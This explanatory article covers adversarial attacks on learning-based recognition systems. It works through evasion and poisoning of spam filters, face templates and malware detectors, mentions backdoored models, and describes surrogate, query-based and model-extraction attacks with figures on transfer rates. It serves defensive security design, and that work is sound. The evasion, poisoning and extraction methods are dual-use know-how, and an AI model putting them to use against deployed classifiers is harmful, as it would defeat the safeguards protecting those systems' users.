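# Designing learning-based recognition systems to withstand attack: threat models, attacker knowledge and defences

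## What does it mean to attack a recognition system?

A recognition system sorts inputs into classes. A spam filter separates spam from legitimate email, a malware detector separates malicious programs from harmless ones, and a face verification system decides whether the person at the camera is who she claims to be. The term covers every step from the sensor or file parser that takes in the input, through the conversion of that input into numbers, to the final decision. One part of the system, the classifier, is built by machine learning, which means an algorithm derives its rules from examples instead of a person writing them.

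Attacking a recognition system means manipulating the data it processes so that it errs in the attacker's favour. Researchers call the study of these attacks and the defences against them adversarial machine learning. An attack need not target the learned part of the system. *Pattern recognition systems under attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) gives examples of systems that fail through a parsing error in preprocessing and others that fail through a subtle weakness of the learning algorithm. An attacker has no reason to target the learning algorithm if a parsing error is easier to exploit.

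### A spam filter, part by part

A basic spam filter reduces each message to a list of features, one for each word in its vocabulary. A feature is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. The filter discards everything else about the message, including word order and layout. Its classifier holds a weight for each word, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words present and labels the message spam if the sum exceeds a decision threshold. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, write this rule as **w · x** > T, where **x** is the list of features, **w** the list of weights and T the threshold.

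The weights come from training data, which consists of messages that people have already labelled. In naive Bayes, the method behind many early filters, a word's weight is essentially the logarithm of how often the word occurs in spam divided by how often it occurs in legitimate mail. In an invented example, "cheap" occurs in 16% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, so the ratio is 8 and the weight is about 2.1. "Pills" occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, which gives it a weight of about 2.3. "Thesis" occurs in 1% of spam and 8% of legitimate mail, so its weight is about −2.1. With a threshold of 3, the filter blocks a message whose only listed words are "cheap" and "pills", because it scores 4.4.

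The filter can block a legitimate message, which is a false positive, or let a spam message through, which is a false negative. Designers count both kinds of error on test data, which are labelled messages not used in training. Raising the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. False positives matter more in email, because losing a job offer does more harm than receiving an unwanted advertisement. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) measured this trade-off in *Adversarial Classification*, using a naive Bayes filter and the archive of a linguistics mailing list, which held 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. When they weighted a false positive ten times as heavily as a false negative, the filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones. When they weighted it a thousand times as heavily, the filter missed 165 and blocked 1.

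### The design cycle and the assumption inside it

The textbook procedure for building a classifier starts with collecting data. The designer then preprocesses the data, which for email means parsing each message and splitting its text into words. The next step is to extract features and select the useful ones, since a mail archive contains far more distinct words than a filter needs. The designer then chooses a learning algorithm and its settings, a step called model selection. Finally, the designer evaluates the classifier's performance and may return to any of the earlier steps.

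The evaluation often relies on cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, which Dalvi and colleagues used, the designer divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, repeats this until every part has been the test set once, and averages the results. This can reveal that a classifier has merely memorised its examples, but not that it is weak against a different kind of mail, because the training and test data come from the same collection. The method assumes that the data the system receives in operation follow the same probability distribution as the data the designer collected. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) calls this the stationarity assumption.

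An adversary who reacts to the classifier breaks this assumption in a particular place. Legitimate correspondents go on writing as before, so the distribution of legitimate mail stays put. The spammer, however, takes each message *x* that the filter would block and sends an altered version, A(*x*), if the alteration is worth her trouble. Dalvi and colleagues write down what happens to the spam. The probability of meeting a message *x′* among the spam is now the summed probability of all the originals that the spammer would turn into *x′*:

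P_A(*x′* | spam) = Σ P(*x* | spam), over every *x* with A(*x*) = *x′*

The spammer chooses A by looking at what the filter blocks, so the distribution of spam now depends on the filter. No archive collected before the filter existed can contain a sample of that distribution. In their simulation, a spammer who knew the filter completely and could add up to 20 words to each message got all 481 spam messages through, up from 94.

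Data also change without any adversary. People take up new topics, products come and go, and the vocabulary of email changes with them. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift and have built learners that adapt to it. Dalvi and colleagues argue that these learners do not solve the adversarial problem, because they do not allow for changes that depend on the classifier itself. A filter that retrains on recent mail will catch up with a new topic, but a spammer responds to the retrained filter by changing the spam again.

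The same experiments allow a rough comparison between drift and attack. To imitate drift, Dalvi and colleagues trained the filter on the linguistics list and tested it on a separate collection of 1,431 emails, whose legitimate messages dealt with conferences and jobs. The filter did only marginally worse than when it was trained on that collection itself, whereas an attack using twenty well-chosen words per message made it useless. Two small archives can't establish how much drift a filter tolerates, and the simulated spammer was unusually well informed, but the attack clearly did more damage than the drift.

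The purpose of testing changes too. Biggio and colleagues point out that, with drift, the evaluator wants to know how quickly a classifier recovers after the data have changed. A security evaluation is meant to find the damaging attacks before anyone deploys the classifier.

### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means altering an input at test time so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A small change can be enough. If a spammer facing the invented filter above writes "che4p" for "cheap", the misspelling matches nothing in the vocabulary, the score falls from 4.4 to 2.3, and the message gets through. Leaving "cheap" alone and adding "thesis" at the bottom has the same effect. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, named this second trick the good word attack and counted it among the most common techniques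 of their day. The choice of words matters. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Lowd and Meek found that padding spam with random words was useless against a naive Bayes filter.

Poisoning happens earlier, in the data the classifier learns from. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) works through a case in face verification. The system stores the average of five photographs as a template for each user, and admits anyone whose face is similar enough to the template of the identity they claim. Because faces change over the years, the system also updates its templates. When a new image matches a template very closely, the system adds it to the average and drops the oldest of the five.

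That update is a training step, and anyone who can stand in front of the camera can influence it. The attacker finds a picture of the victim on a social network, prints it and holds it up to the camera. She then presents a sequence of fakes that gradually look more like her, each close enough to the current template to be included in the average and shift the template towards her own face. In the attacker–victim pair for which Roli and colleagues show results, the system was already accepting the attacker as the victim with high probability about halfway through the sequence, and had begun to reject the victim. By the end, the stored template is the attacker's own face, so she no longer needs a fake.

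Poisoning can also aim to cause false positives. Virus Bulletin describes a test in which a poisoned spam filter leaned towards classifying everything as spam and blocked more legitimate mail. An attacker who wants users to stop trusting the filter may prefer this to getting a few spam messages past it.

### How the field began

Attacks on recognition systems are older than the theory about them. In 2002 Tsutomu Matsumoto of Yokohama National University tested whether fingerprint readers would accept fingers made of gelatin. According to Down To Earth's *Fallible Detective* (2002), he poured gelatin into plastic moulds of real fingers and had five people make hundreds of attempts on 11 devices. A news report circulated on the Information Security News mailing list said that the ingredients cost $10 and that the technique had defeated all 11 commercial readers. It also quoted a technology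 chief at the fingerprint company Digital Persona, who was not surprised that the technique worked, but called the process fairly elaborate and stressed that it had worked in a laboratory.

He had a point about the laboratory, but the experiment also exposed a gap in how the industry tested its products. Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002) remarked in *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems* that hardly anyone had disclosed evaluations against artificial fingers. In a talk that May, Matsumoto (2002) asked for assessments of security against fraud as well as the usual ones of accuracy.

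The theory came from work on spam filtering. Dalvi and colleagues treated classification as a game in which the spammer loses utility with each change to a message and gains it when the message gets through, while the filter's designer computes the best response. They assumed that the spammer knows everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek thought this unrealistic and, a year later, studied an attacker who starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and learns the rest by sending test messages. In 2006, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley extended the question to learning systems in general in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, which offered a taxonomy of attacks and a range of defences. Their 2010 follow-up, *The Security of Machine Learning*, defined an algorithm for secure learning as one that performs well in adversarial conditions.

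By 2013, deep networks, which are models with many layers, had just begun to dominate image recognition. That year, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to a picture could make such a network misclassify it. The result puzzled them because the same networks did very well on ordinary test images. They suggested that the misleading images might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, but still lie close to virtually every ordinary image, much as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. If they were right, a high test score does not measure how a network handles such images, which is another form of the weakness in the stationarity assumption.

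Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simpler explanation that the networks behave too much like linear functions. In a linear function, small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output, as the weights of a few inserted words do in a spam filter.

Many later papers date the field from this discovery. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) object that work on deep networks rediscovered phenomena that earlier researchers had explored, and they date the first seminal work to 2004. They have a stake in the matter, having published on such attacks before deep networks were involved, but a 2007 workshop on learning in adversarial environments at the machine-learning conference NIPS supports their view that the field is older. The deep-network papers added attacks that used changes too small for a human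 to see, in a task with no obvious attacker, and they brought the field a far larger audience.

### Image spam and two kinds of arms race

While researchers were working on good words, spammers found a way around word-based filters. According to Biggio and Roli, they began putting the sales pitch in an attached picture in 2005. The text classifier could still weigh words as well as before, but it received no incriminating ones because the parser in front of it did not read pictures.

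Image spam reached massive volumes in 2006 and 2007. Filter makers responded by computing signatures of known spam images to recognise repeats, and by using optical character recognition (OCR) to extract text from images and pass it to the ordinary text filter. Spammers then added random noise to each image, which changed its signature and defeated the OCR. The resulting images looked much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. Researchers responded with classifiers that ignored the text and learned from visual features of the image.

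Image spam then declined, but Roli and colleagues leave the cause open. They suggest that the countermeasures may have deterred spammers, or that the images may have become too expensive to generate and send.

Roli and colleagues call this pattern a reactive arms race. The attacker studies the system and devises an attack, the designer studies the attack and then retrains the classifier or adds features that detect it, and the attacker starts again. Each side learns only from what the other has already done, and the designer always moves second. Retraining may not bring any lasting improvement. Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated rounds between a spammer who adds words and a filter that adapts, and the two never reached an equilibrium. When the spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, those words became common in spam and stopped helping her evade the filter. Once she dropped them,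 the filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail again, and she went back to using them a round later, so the filter's performance alternated between the same two levels.

In a proactive arms race, the designer models a plausible attacker before deployment, simulates the attack, measures the damage, builds a countermeasure if the damage warrants one, and repeats the process on the new design. A spam filter designer working this way in 2004 might have asked how the filter would handle a message with no text. This process can also change which classifier the designer picks. Biggio and colleagues compared eight spam filters that performed almost equally well on unaltered mail and found that their performance fell at very different rates under simulated attack.

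Roli and colleagues claim only a modest benefit from anticipating attacks. It forces the adversary to spend more time, skill and money on each new attack, which slows the race but doesn't end it. A simulation also cannot cover aspects of the adversary that the designer does not know or that later change. They therefore recommend anticipating attacks as a complement to the reactive cycle, which must continue. Simulating an attack also requires the designer to specify details, such as how many words the spammer may change in a message and whether she has seen the weights.

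## What must a threat model state?

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and ability to manipulate data. Biggio and colleagues proposed this scheme in 2014. They also proposed assuming that the attacker acts rationally, so that the designer can derive the best attack strategy from these three parts and simulate it. Earlier researchers had simulated attacks too, but mostly with procedures built for one application, so a designer working on fingerprints could not simply reuse a procedure made for spam. Biggio and Roli later extended the scheme, including to classifiers with more than two classes.

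The spam example in the 2014 paper shows how much detail a threat model needs. The spammer wants to maximise the share of her messages that pass the filter. She knows which words the filter uses as features, the type of classifier, the weight of every word and the decision threshold. She can alter all of her own messages but nobody else's, and only after training has finished. She can add or misspell any words in each message, up to a fixed number. Biggio and colleagues note that the model can leave open whether she has seen the training data or can send test messages, because she already knows the weights and would learn nothing more from either.

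### The attacker's goal

The attacker's goal includes the kind of security violation she wants. An integrity violation gets her past the system while it works normally for everyone else, as when a malware author gets a program past a detector. An availability violation deprives legitimate users of the service, as when a poisoned spam filter blocks ordinary mail. A privacy violation gives her confidential information about the system, its users or its data.

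The attacker's goal also includes which users or inputs she cares about. An attack is targeted if she is after a particular user or a few particular inputs, and indiscriminate if any will do, with many degrees in between. The impostor who gradually replaced one user's face template with her own carried out a targeted attack. A spammer's attack is usually indiscriminate, because she doesn't mind which of her messages get through.

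Biggio and Roli also distinguished between specific and generic errors. They attacked the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot, which sorts pictures into 28 kinds of object, and altered a picture of a laundry detergent until the system labelled it a cup. An attacker who needs the answer "cup" wants a specific error, whereas one who will accept any answer except "detergent" wants a generic error. With only two classes, as in a spam filter, the distinction disappears. The term "targeted" can be confusing because some researchers use it for attacks that aim at a specific error. Whether an attack targets particular inputs is independent of whether it aims at a specific error. For example, an attacker who wants the robot to take every object for a cup is indiscriminate about inputs but specific about the error.

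In a privacy attack, the attacker wants to extract information rather than cause a wrong answer. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, which is sensitive if, say, every record came from a patient with the same disease. It works because a model often behaves differently on its training records than on new ones. Data reconstruction recovers the content of training records. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes both from model extraction, in which the attacker learns about the model itself. It warns that encrypting the data during training doesn't prevent these attacks, since anyone who can query the finished model may still extract information from it.

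Biggio and Roli arrange the main attacks in a grid by the type of security violation and the data the attacker manipulates. Two of the six cells are empty.

| Data the attacker manipulates | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data, including queries | Evasion | None listed | Model extraction, model inversion |
| Training data | Poisoning for chosen errors, including backdoors | Poisoning for as many errors as possible | None listed |

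Model inversion reconstructs private data, such as a user's face template, from a model's outputs. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the classifier behaves normally except on inputs that carry a trigger chosen by the attacker.

### Knowledge and capability

Biggio and colleagues ask the designer to specify what the attacker knows about each component of the system: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any feedback the attacker can get by submitting inputs. An attacker who knows all of this is called white-box, one who can only submit inputs and observe outputs is called black-box, and there are many gray-box cases between them.

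The designer must state four things about capability: whether the attacker can influence training data or only test data, how many samples of each class she controls, which features she can change and how far, and whether she can change the proportions of the classes. Feature changes have limits because a malware author, for example, gains nothing if she breaks her own program. Class proportions are easy to forget, but a spammer who sends ten times as many messages changes the mix of mail that reaches the filter, even if every message looks the same as before.

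### Deriving the attack

Biggio and Roli write the strategy as a constrained optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker's task is to

maximise G(D′, θ) over all D′ in Φ(D)

Here D is the set of samples the attacker starts with, such as her unaltered spam messages, and D′ is an altered version of that set. Φ(D) is the set of all altered versions she can produce, so it expresses her capability. θ is everything she knows about the system. G is a number that measures how well the altered samples serve her goal.

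For evasion she can treat each sample separately. Let *x* be the original input, *x′* the altered one and *k* the true class. The classifier gives every class *i* a confidence score f_i(*x′*) and picks the class with the highest. For a generic error, the attacker's task is to

maximise [highest f_l(*x′*) among the classes *l* other than *k*] − f_k(*x′*)

subject to d(*x*, *x′*) ≤ d_max and *x*_low ≤ *x′* ≤ *x*_high

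The attacker maximises the lead of the highest-scoring wrong class over the true one. For a specific error, she instead maximises the lead of the class she wants over all the others. The function d measures how far the altered input is from the original, and d_max is the largest distance allowed. The bounds *x*_low and *x*_high limit each feature individually. In a picture, they keep every pixel value between 0 and 255, and the designer can also lock a pixel by setting both bounds to its original value. Biggio and Roli suggest locking the background to simulate an attacker who can alter an object but not its surroundings.

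The problem is easy to solve for a spam filter with one weight per word. The spammer ranks the words by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign, and works down the list, misspelling each word that counts against her and adding each word that counts in her favour, until she runs out of allowed changes. In the invented filter described earlier, a message containing "pills" (2.3) and "cheap" (2.1) scores 4.4 against a threshold of 3. With one change, she misspells "pills" and the score drops to 2.1. With a second she misspells "cheap" and reaches 0, and with a third she adds "thesis" and reaches −2.1.

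The first change alone was enough to get the message through. Many researchers define an adversarial example as the smallest change that causes an error, which Biggio and Roli consider a misconception where security is concerned. The smallest change measures how sensitive a classifier is, but an attacker who may change three words has no reason to stop at one, especially if she is unsure of the threshold. By simulating an attacker who makes every change she is allowed, the designer can measure how far performance can fall under that limit, a worst case that the average of the smallest successful changes does not show.

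In poisoning, the attacker's samples affect the outcome only through the classifier that the designer trains on them. The optimisation therefore contains a second one:

maximise L(D_val, w*) over all D′ in Φ(D)

where w* is the w that minimises L_train(D_tr ∪ D′, w)

The second line describes training. D_tr is the clean training data, D′ is the attacker's set of poisoning samples, and ∪ means the learning algorithm receives both together. The classifier's parameters, such as the word weights, are w. The algorithm finds them by minimising L_train, usually the training error plus a penalty for complexity, and w* is the result. The first line describes the attacker's goal. D_val is a separate set of untampered samples, and L measures how badly the poisoned classifier does on them.

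This version produces as many errors of any kind as possible. To get specific errors, the attacker replaces the labels in D_val with the wrong labels she wants and *minimises* L, so that the classifier learns to predict those labels. Both versions take much more computation than evasion, because every change to the poisoning samples changes the trained classifier.

### Where in the life cycle the attacker sits

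The 2014 scheme was built around manipulated data. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks first by life-cycle stage, training or deployment, and then by what the attacker controls at that stage. Besides training and test data, it lists control of the model's parameters and of source code. Someone with control of the code could alter an open-source library that the designer uses for training, without touching the training data. This matters more as designers download pre-trained models or pay others to train them. Biggio and Roli had mentioned backdoored models that attackers release for others to adopt, but classed them under training data in their grid.

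NIST's list of capabilities also includes a restriction that Vassilev and colleagues call the label limit. In many systems, an outsider can contribute training samples but can't decide how the designer labels them. Poisoning that works under this restriction is called clean-label poisoning, and checking the labels won't reveal it, because they are correct. The 2014 scheme covers which samples the attacker controls and which features she can alter, but has no separate entry for labels.

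The taxonomy also fills the empty cell for availability attacks on test data. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs that make the model use unusually large amounts of energy and time, so that other users have to wait. She only needs query access to the model. The classifier may still answer every query correctly, so a designer who measures only classification errors would miss the attack.

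However, NIST's taxonomy has no counterpart to G. A designer can use the taxonomy to list attacks to consider, but still needs an objective and a set of allowed changes to simulate any of them.

### When attackers work together

*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker by seven properties. It adds the attacker's role, which is her place in the chain of people who build and use the system. The eight roles include the owner of the raw data, the supplier of the code and the client who sends queries. *SoK* also separates knowledge of the model from knowledge of the data, and records how many times the attacker can query the model: never, once, a fixed number of times or without limit. The 2014 scheme counts feedback from queries as knowledge, and includes the number of queries only if the designer writes it into the goal.

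The remaining properties are the attacker's objective, whether she departs from her role's prescribed procedure or only observes, and whether she adjusts her queries based on earlier answers. Duddu and colleagues call an attacker who adjusts her queries "adaptive", but machine-learning researchers mostly use that word for an attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

The seven-part description is meant for combining attackers. For instance, an attacker sends a model many queries in search of an adversarial example and throws away the answers once she finds one. A second attacker who wants to copy the model could use those answers, so the two have a reason to trade them or share the cost of the queries. Biggio and colleagues' threat model can represent several kinds of manipulation at once, such as simultaneous attacks on the face and fingerprint parts of a biometric system, but it describes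 a single adversary.

Duddu and colleagues found 28 earlier papers that combined poisoning with a later attack on the trained model, many of them about privacy. In several, poisoning made membership inference more effective by widening the difference between the model's behaviour on training records and on other records. These attacks fill the other empty cell in the grid, for privacy attacks through training data.

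They also ran their own experiments. In one, the attacker tried to tell whether 45% or 55% of the faces in a model's training data were male. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Using surrogate models she had trained independently, she was right 70% of the time on average, though results varied widely between runs. Using surrogates copied from the target by a model-extraction attack, she was right 99% of the time. Another experiment suggests that some attacks interfere with each other. When they poisoned an image classifier, copies of it agreed with the original less often. But the poisoning also cut the original's accuracy from 62% to 34% on one of the two datasets, so it's hard to say how large the effect would be with subtler poisoning.

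These results show that the output of one attack can improve another. They are weaker evidence that separate attackers cooperate this way. Duddu and colleagues claim that colluding adversaries already exist, but their examples come from other kinds of crime, such as markets where thieves sell stolen data to identity fraudsters.

### Is the attacker a single rational optimiser?

A designer can often replace a group of attackers with one attacker who has everything its members have. Duddu and colleagues' analysis supports this for attackers' knowledge. An attacker with white-box access doesn't need a copied model, so a designer who has tested against her has already covered the case where she buys a copy from someone else. The replacement fails if the designer overlooks how groups get around individual limits. For example, if each customer is limited to a thousand queries, ten customers who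 pool their answers can get ten thousand.

Assuming that the attacker is rational is fairly safe, provided that the goal is right. If the designer has found the best attack for a given goal, knowledge and capability, a careless attacker with the same goal and no greater knowledge or capability can't do more damage by that measure. But designers rarely know they have found the best attack. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it in the most aggressive way they could think of. Against a nonlinear classifier, the attack succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files, but it suited linear classifiers and was poorly optimised for this one. Biggio, Roli and others then devised an attack that followed the gradient of the classifier's own function (the direction in which its output changes fastest), and Šrndić and Laskov used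 it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

Getting the attacker's goal wrong is worse, because a better optimiser won't correct it. Biggio and Roli doubt that real attackers always have the goals researchers assume, and suggest using observed attacks to check. They mention an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab fed false examples into VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, so that competitors' products would flag harmless files. Kaspersky denied it. Whether or not it happened, a competitor could rationally have that aim, and a designer who has simulated only malware authors has no estimate of the damage such a competitor could do.

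A threat model should also address the attacker's costs. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer alters a message only if the gain outweighs the cost, whereas the spammer in the 2014 example always uses her full allowance. A model with a fixed allowance is simpler to test, but it can't show that a defence has made an attack too expensive to be worthwhile, as may have happened with image spam. The designer can include costs in the general form by subtracting them from G.

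### One malware detector, two threat models

Suppose a company sells a malware detector for office computers. The detector examines a program file without running it, using features such as the file's text strings and the system functions it calls. Every week the company retrains the detector on files that customers and outsiders submit. The two attackers below are invented.

| | Ransomware author | Rival of a software maker |
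|---|---|---|
| Goal | Integrity, indiscriminate: make the detector pass as many of her programs as possible | Availability, targeted: make the detector block one accounting program |
| Knowledge | Knows the kinds of feature; owns a copy of the detector and can test files on it without limit | Knows that the company retrains on submissions; owns a copy of the accounting program |
| Capability | Alters her own programs after training, as long as they still run | Submits up to 500 files a week, but cannot choose their labels |
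| Strategy | Adds strings and function calls typical of harmless software until the "harmless" score is as high as possible | Submits real malware padded with strings from the accounting program |
| First design measures | Features that added content cannot easily shift; a second check while the program runs | A cap on training files from any one source; a test on known legitimate programs before each release |

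The rival's files are malware, so the company labels them correctly. But after retraining, the classifier treats the accounting program's strings as signs of malware. Biggio and Roli describe a similar attack in which Nelson and colleagues used spam containing words from legitimate mail to make a spam filter block the legitimate mail.

The company needs a different test for each attacker. For the ransomware author, it alters malicious programs and counts how many the finished detector misses. For the rival, it poisons the training set, retrains the detector, and counts false positives on unaltered legitimate programs. A detector could do very well on one test and fail the other.

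The two designs conflict over the weekly retraining. To defend against the ransomware author, the company would like to train on every new file as soon as it arrives, because each variant the classifier learns forces her to make another. But the rival can attack only by submitting files, so to defend against the rival, the company would hold new files back until it had checked where they came from and how they affected the classifier. That delay would give the newest ransomware a better chance of going undetected.

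## How much should a designer assume the attacker knows?

Biggio and Roli write θ, the attacker's knowledge in her optimisation problem, as a list of the training data D_tr, the feature set X, the learning algorithm f and the trained parameters w:

θ = (D_tr, X, f, w)

An attacker who doesn't know a component has to estimate it. Biggio and Roli mark estimates with a hat, so D̂ is a data set she has collected herself and ŵ is the set of parameters she gets by training on it. The 2014 scheme lists feedback from queries separately, but Biggio and Roli treat it only as a way to improve her estimates.

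### From perfect knowledge to "zero" knowledge

| Level | Training data | Features | Learning algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (gray-box) | Similar data | Known | Known | Estimated |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (gray-box) | Similar data | Known | Another algorithm | Estimated |
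| "Zero" knowledge (black-box) | Similar data | Guessed | Another algorithm | Estimated |

The spammer who ranks words by their true weights has perfect knowledge. A spammer without the weights or the training archive can collect her own spam and legitimate mail, train a naive Bayes filter on it, and rank words by the surrogate's weights. Her weight for "thesis" might be −1.6 instead of the true −2.1. Such errors hardly matter for choosing which words to add or misspell, as long as the order is about right, but they matter more when she judges how many changes are enough to get past the filter.

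An attacker who doesn't know that the filter uses naive Bayes trains some other classifier, finds words that fool it, and hopes that the same words fool the filter. She may do this even when she knows the algorithm. Decision trees, for example, have no gradient to follow, so it can be easier to prepare the attack on a smoother model and try the result on the tree.

Several research groups have claimed successful attacks with no substantial knowledge of the features, the algorithm or the training data. Biggio and Roli think this claim needs qualifying, because any user of a classifier knows what it is for, and so roughly what kind of data its designer trained it on. The attacker also has to know which changes can affect the features. If a malware detector runs each program and records its behaviour, for example, an attacker who adds code that never executes will change nothing the detector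 measures and will learn nothing from its output. Attackers of image classifiers easily meet this requirement, because everyone knows that the inputs are pixels.

A black-box test still has to specify what the simulated attacker starts with. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) assumed an attacker with no knowledge of the model or its training data, but she knew the inputs were images, chose a type of network suited to images, and had a few representative examples. When they queried a classifier with random noise instead of such examples, the surrogate model they trained on its answers failed to learn.

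### Preparing the attack on a surrogate

The simplest way for an attacker to make up for missing knowledge of the target is to craft an adversarial example against a surrogate model and rely on it also fooling the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines this setting strictly, giving the attacker full access to one or more surrogates but no queries to the target until the adversarial example is ready.

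Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explained when this works by treating the target's loss, the measure of how wrong its answer is, as linear over small changes. Let **g** be the gradient of the target's loss at the original input, and suppose the attacker can move the input a distance ε. With perfect knowledge she moves along **g** and raises the loss by ε‖**g**‖, where ‖**g**‖ is the gradient's length. With a surrogate she moves along the surrogate's gradient instead. If the angle between the two gradients is φ, the target's loss rises by

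ε ‖**g**‖ cos φ

An attacker whose surrogate gradient is at 60 degrees to the target's keeps half of the white-box effect, and at 90 degrees she keeps none. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so an attack transfers only if the two models have learned something similar. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of their surrogates did correlate with those of the targets.

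The formula contains two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues identified: the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's. The third is how irregular the surrogate's loss is. A complex surrogate's loss can have many small bumps, and the attacker may end up on one that the target's loss does not share, so simpler surrogates usually work better. The three factors applied to poisoning as well as evasion in tests on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces.

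The attacker also benefits from changing the input as much as the limit allows, because an input that fools the surrogate with high confidence is more likely to fool the target too, even if the target's decision boundary is slightly different. The attacker still has no guarantee of success, a weakness that *Contract And Conquer* (2026) attributes to black-box attacks in general.

### Working from the target's answers

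An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a surrogate. If the system returns a score, she can change one feature slightly, observe how the score moves, and repeat this for every feature. She uses the results to estimate the gradient, takes a step in that direction, and starts again. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so testing each one separately takes about 150,000 queries per step. Attackers can reduce the number of queries by changing many values at once in random combinations, or by using search methods that don't need a gradient. Vassilev and colleagues list discrete and Bayesian optimisation among the alternatives.

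An attacker learns less from a label than from a score because the label changes only when the input crosses the decision boundary, so she has to find the boundary first. Suppose the spammer in Lowd and Meek's work has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and they differ in 100 words. She can turn one into the other word by word. She tests the version halfway between them, then keeps halving the range in which the label changes. After about seven queries, she has two versions that differ by one word and fall on opposite sides of the boundary. The blocked one is close to the threshold, so she adds each candidate word to it separately, and any word that gets the message through is a good word. Testing 1,000 candidates takes 1,000 queries.

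Model extraction, or model stealing, also requires querying the target, but the attacker uses the answers as training labels for a surrogate model. Once she has a good copy, she can use it to prepare any number of attacks without querying the target again.

Papernot and colleagues showed how to do this with labels alone. They asked the target to label a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit for a target that reads handwritten digits, and trained a surrogate network on the answers. For each image, they then calculated which way to change the pixels to move the surrogate's output, took a step in that direction, and asked the target to label the result. They retrained the surrogate on the enlarged set, which doubles each round, so 100 images become 3,200 after five rounds. The method queries the target on inputs where the surrogate's output varies, because matching the target's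 decision boundaries matters more to the attacker than having an accurate classifier.

The researchers tested the method on models hosted by three companies. A network at MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples prepared on the researchers' surrogate. When the surrogate used logistic regression, a simple linear method, the misclassification rates were 96.19% at Amazon and 88.94% at Google. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports the same two results, obtained using label queries for 800 inputs.

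These were real commercial services, but the researchers had created the models through their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes the Google service those researchers attacked, which customers trained on their own data, from Google's Cloud Vision service, which Google had already trained on large amounts of its own data. The attack on the first service shows that hiding the algorithm and parameters gave little protection, but it is weaker evidence about a system whose task and data the attacker has to guess.

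Harder tasks also require many more queries. In one experiment on small colour photographs, an attacker who had no images of her own needed 20 million queries to build a copy with 81% accuracy. At a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand queries, that copy would cost $20,000, while 800 queries would cost 80 cents.

### How often attacks transfer

The rates from 2016 came from attackers who had fitted their surrogates to the target's answers. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured transfer without those answers. They trained 60 deepfake detectors, which decide whether a picture of a face is genuine or manipulated by AI, by combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of training data. For each detector, they altered 2,000 manipulated pictures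 so that it would accept them as genuine, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. They then tested every altered picture on the other 59 detectors.

AutoAttack, a standard collection of attack methods, fooled the detector it was prepared on 99.78% of the time, but another detector only 7.21% of the time on average. A second attack, which looks for changes that survive slight rotation, shifting, scaling and noise, fooled the detector it was prepared on 99.96% of the time and others 19.52% of the time.

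The averages hide large differences between pairs. With AutoAttack, sharing a network design raised the success rate by 22 percentage points, other things being equal. With the second attack, shared pretraining had the largest effect, at 21 points, followed by shared training data, at 19. Designers often start from a pre-trained model that anyone can download, so an attacker may have an important part of the target without stealing anything.

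Mamede and colleagues also counted how many pictures got past a detector in at least one altered version. With all the other detectors as surrogates, 96.37% did. The figure was still 64.48% when they excluded every surrogate that had the target's network design or whose training data contained all of the target's manipulated images. They call these results upper bounds for the surrogates they had, because an attacker who gets no feedback cannot know which version will work. But the stricter condition left only 30 to 40 surrogates, which with two attacks makes 60 to 80 versions of each picture. An attacker who can submit that many and see the verdicts can find out which ones work.

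The detectors were not especially good. They averaged 75.3% on a mixture of all the manipulation types, where guessing would score 50%, and each configuration was trained only once. The exact rates may not carry over to stronger commercial detectors. But the gap between one blind attempt and several dozen attempts with feedback is large enough that a designer should be wary of any single figure for transferability.

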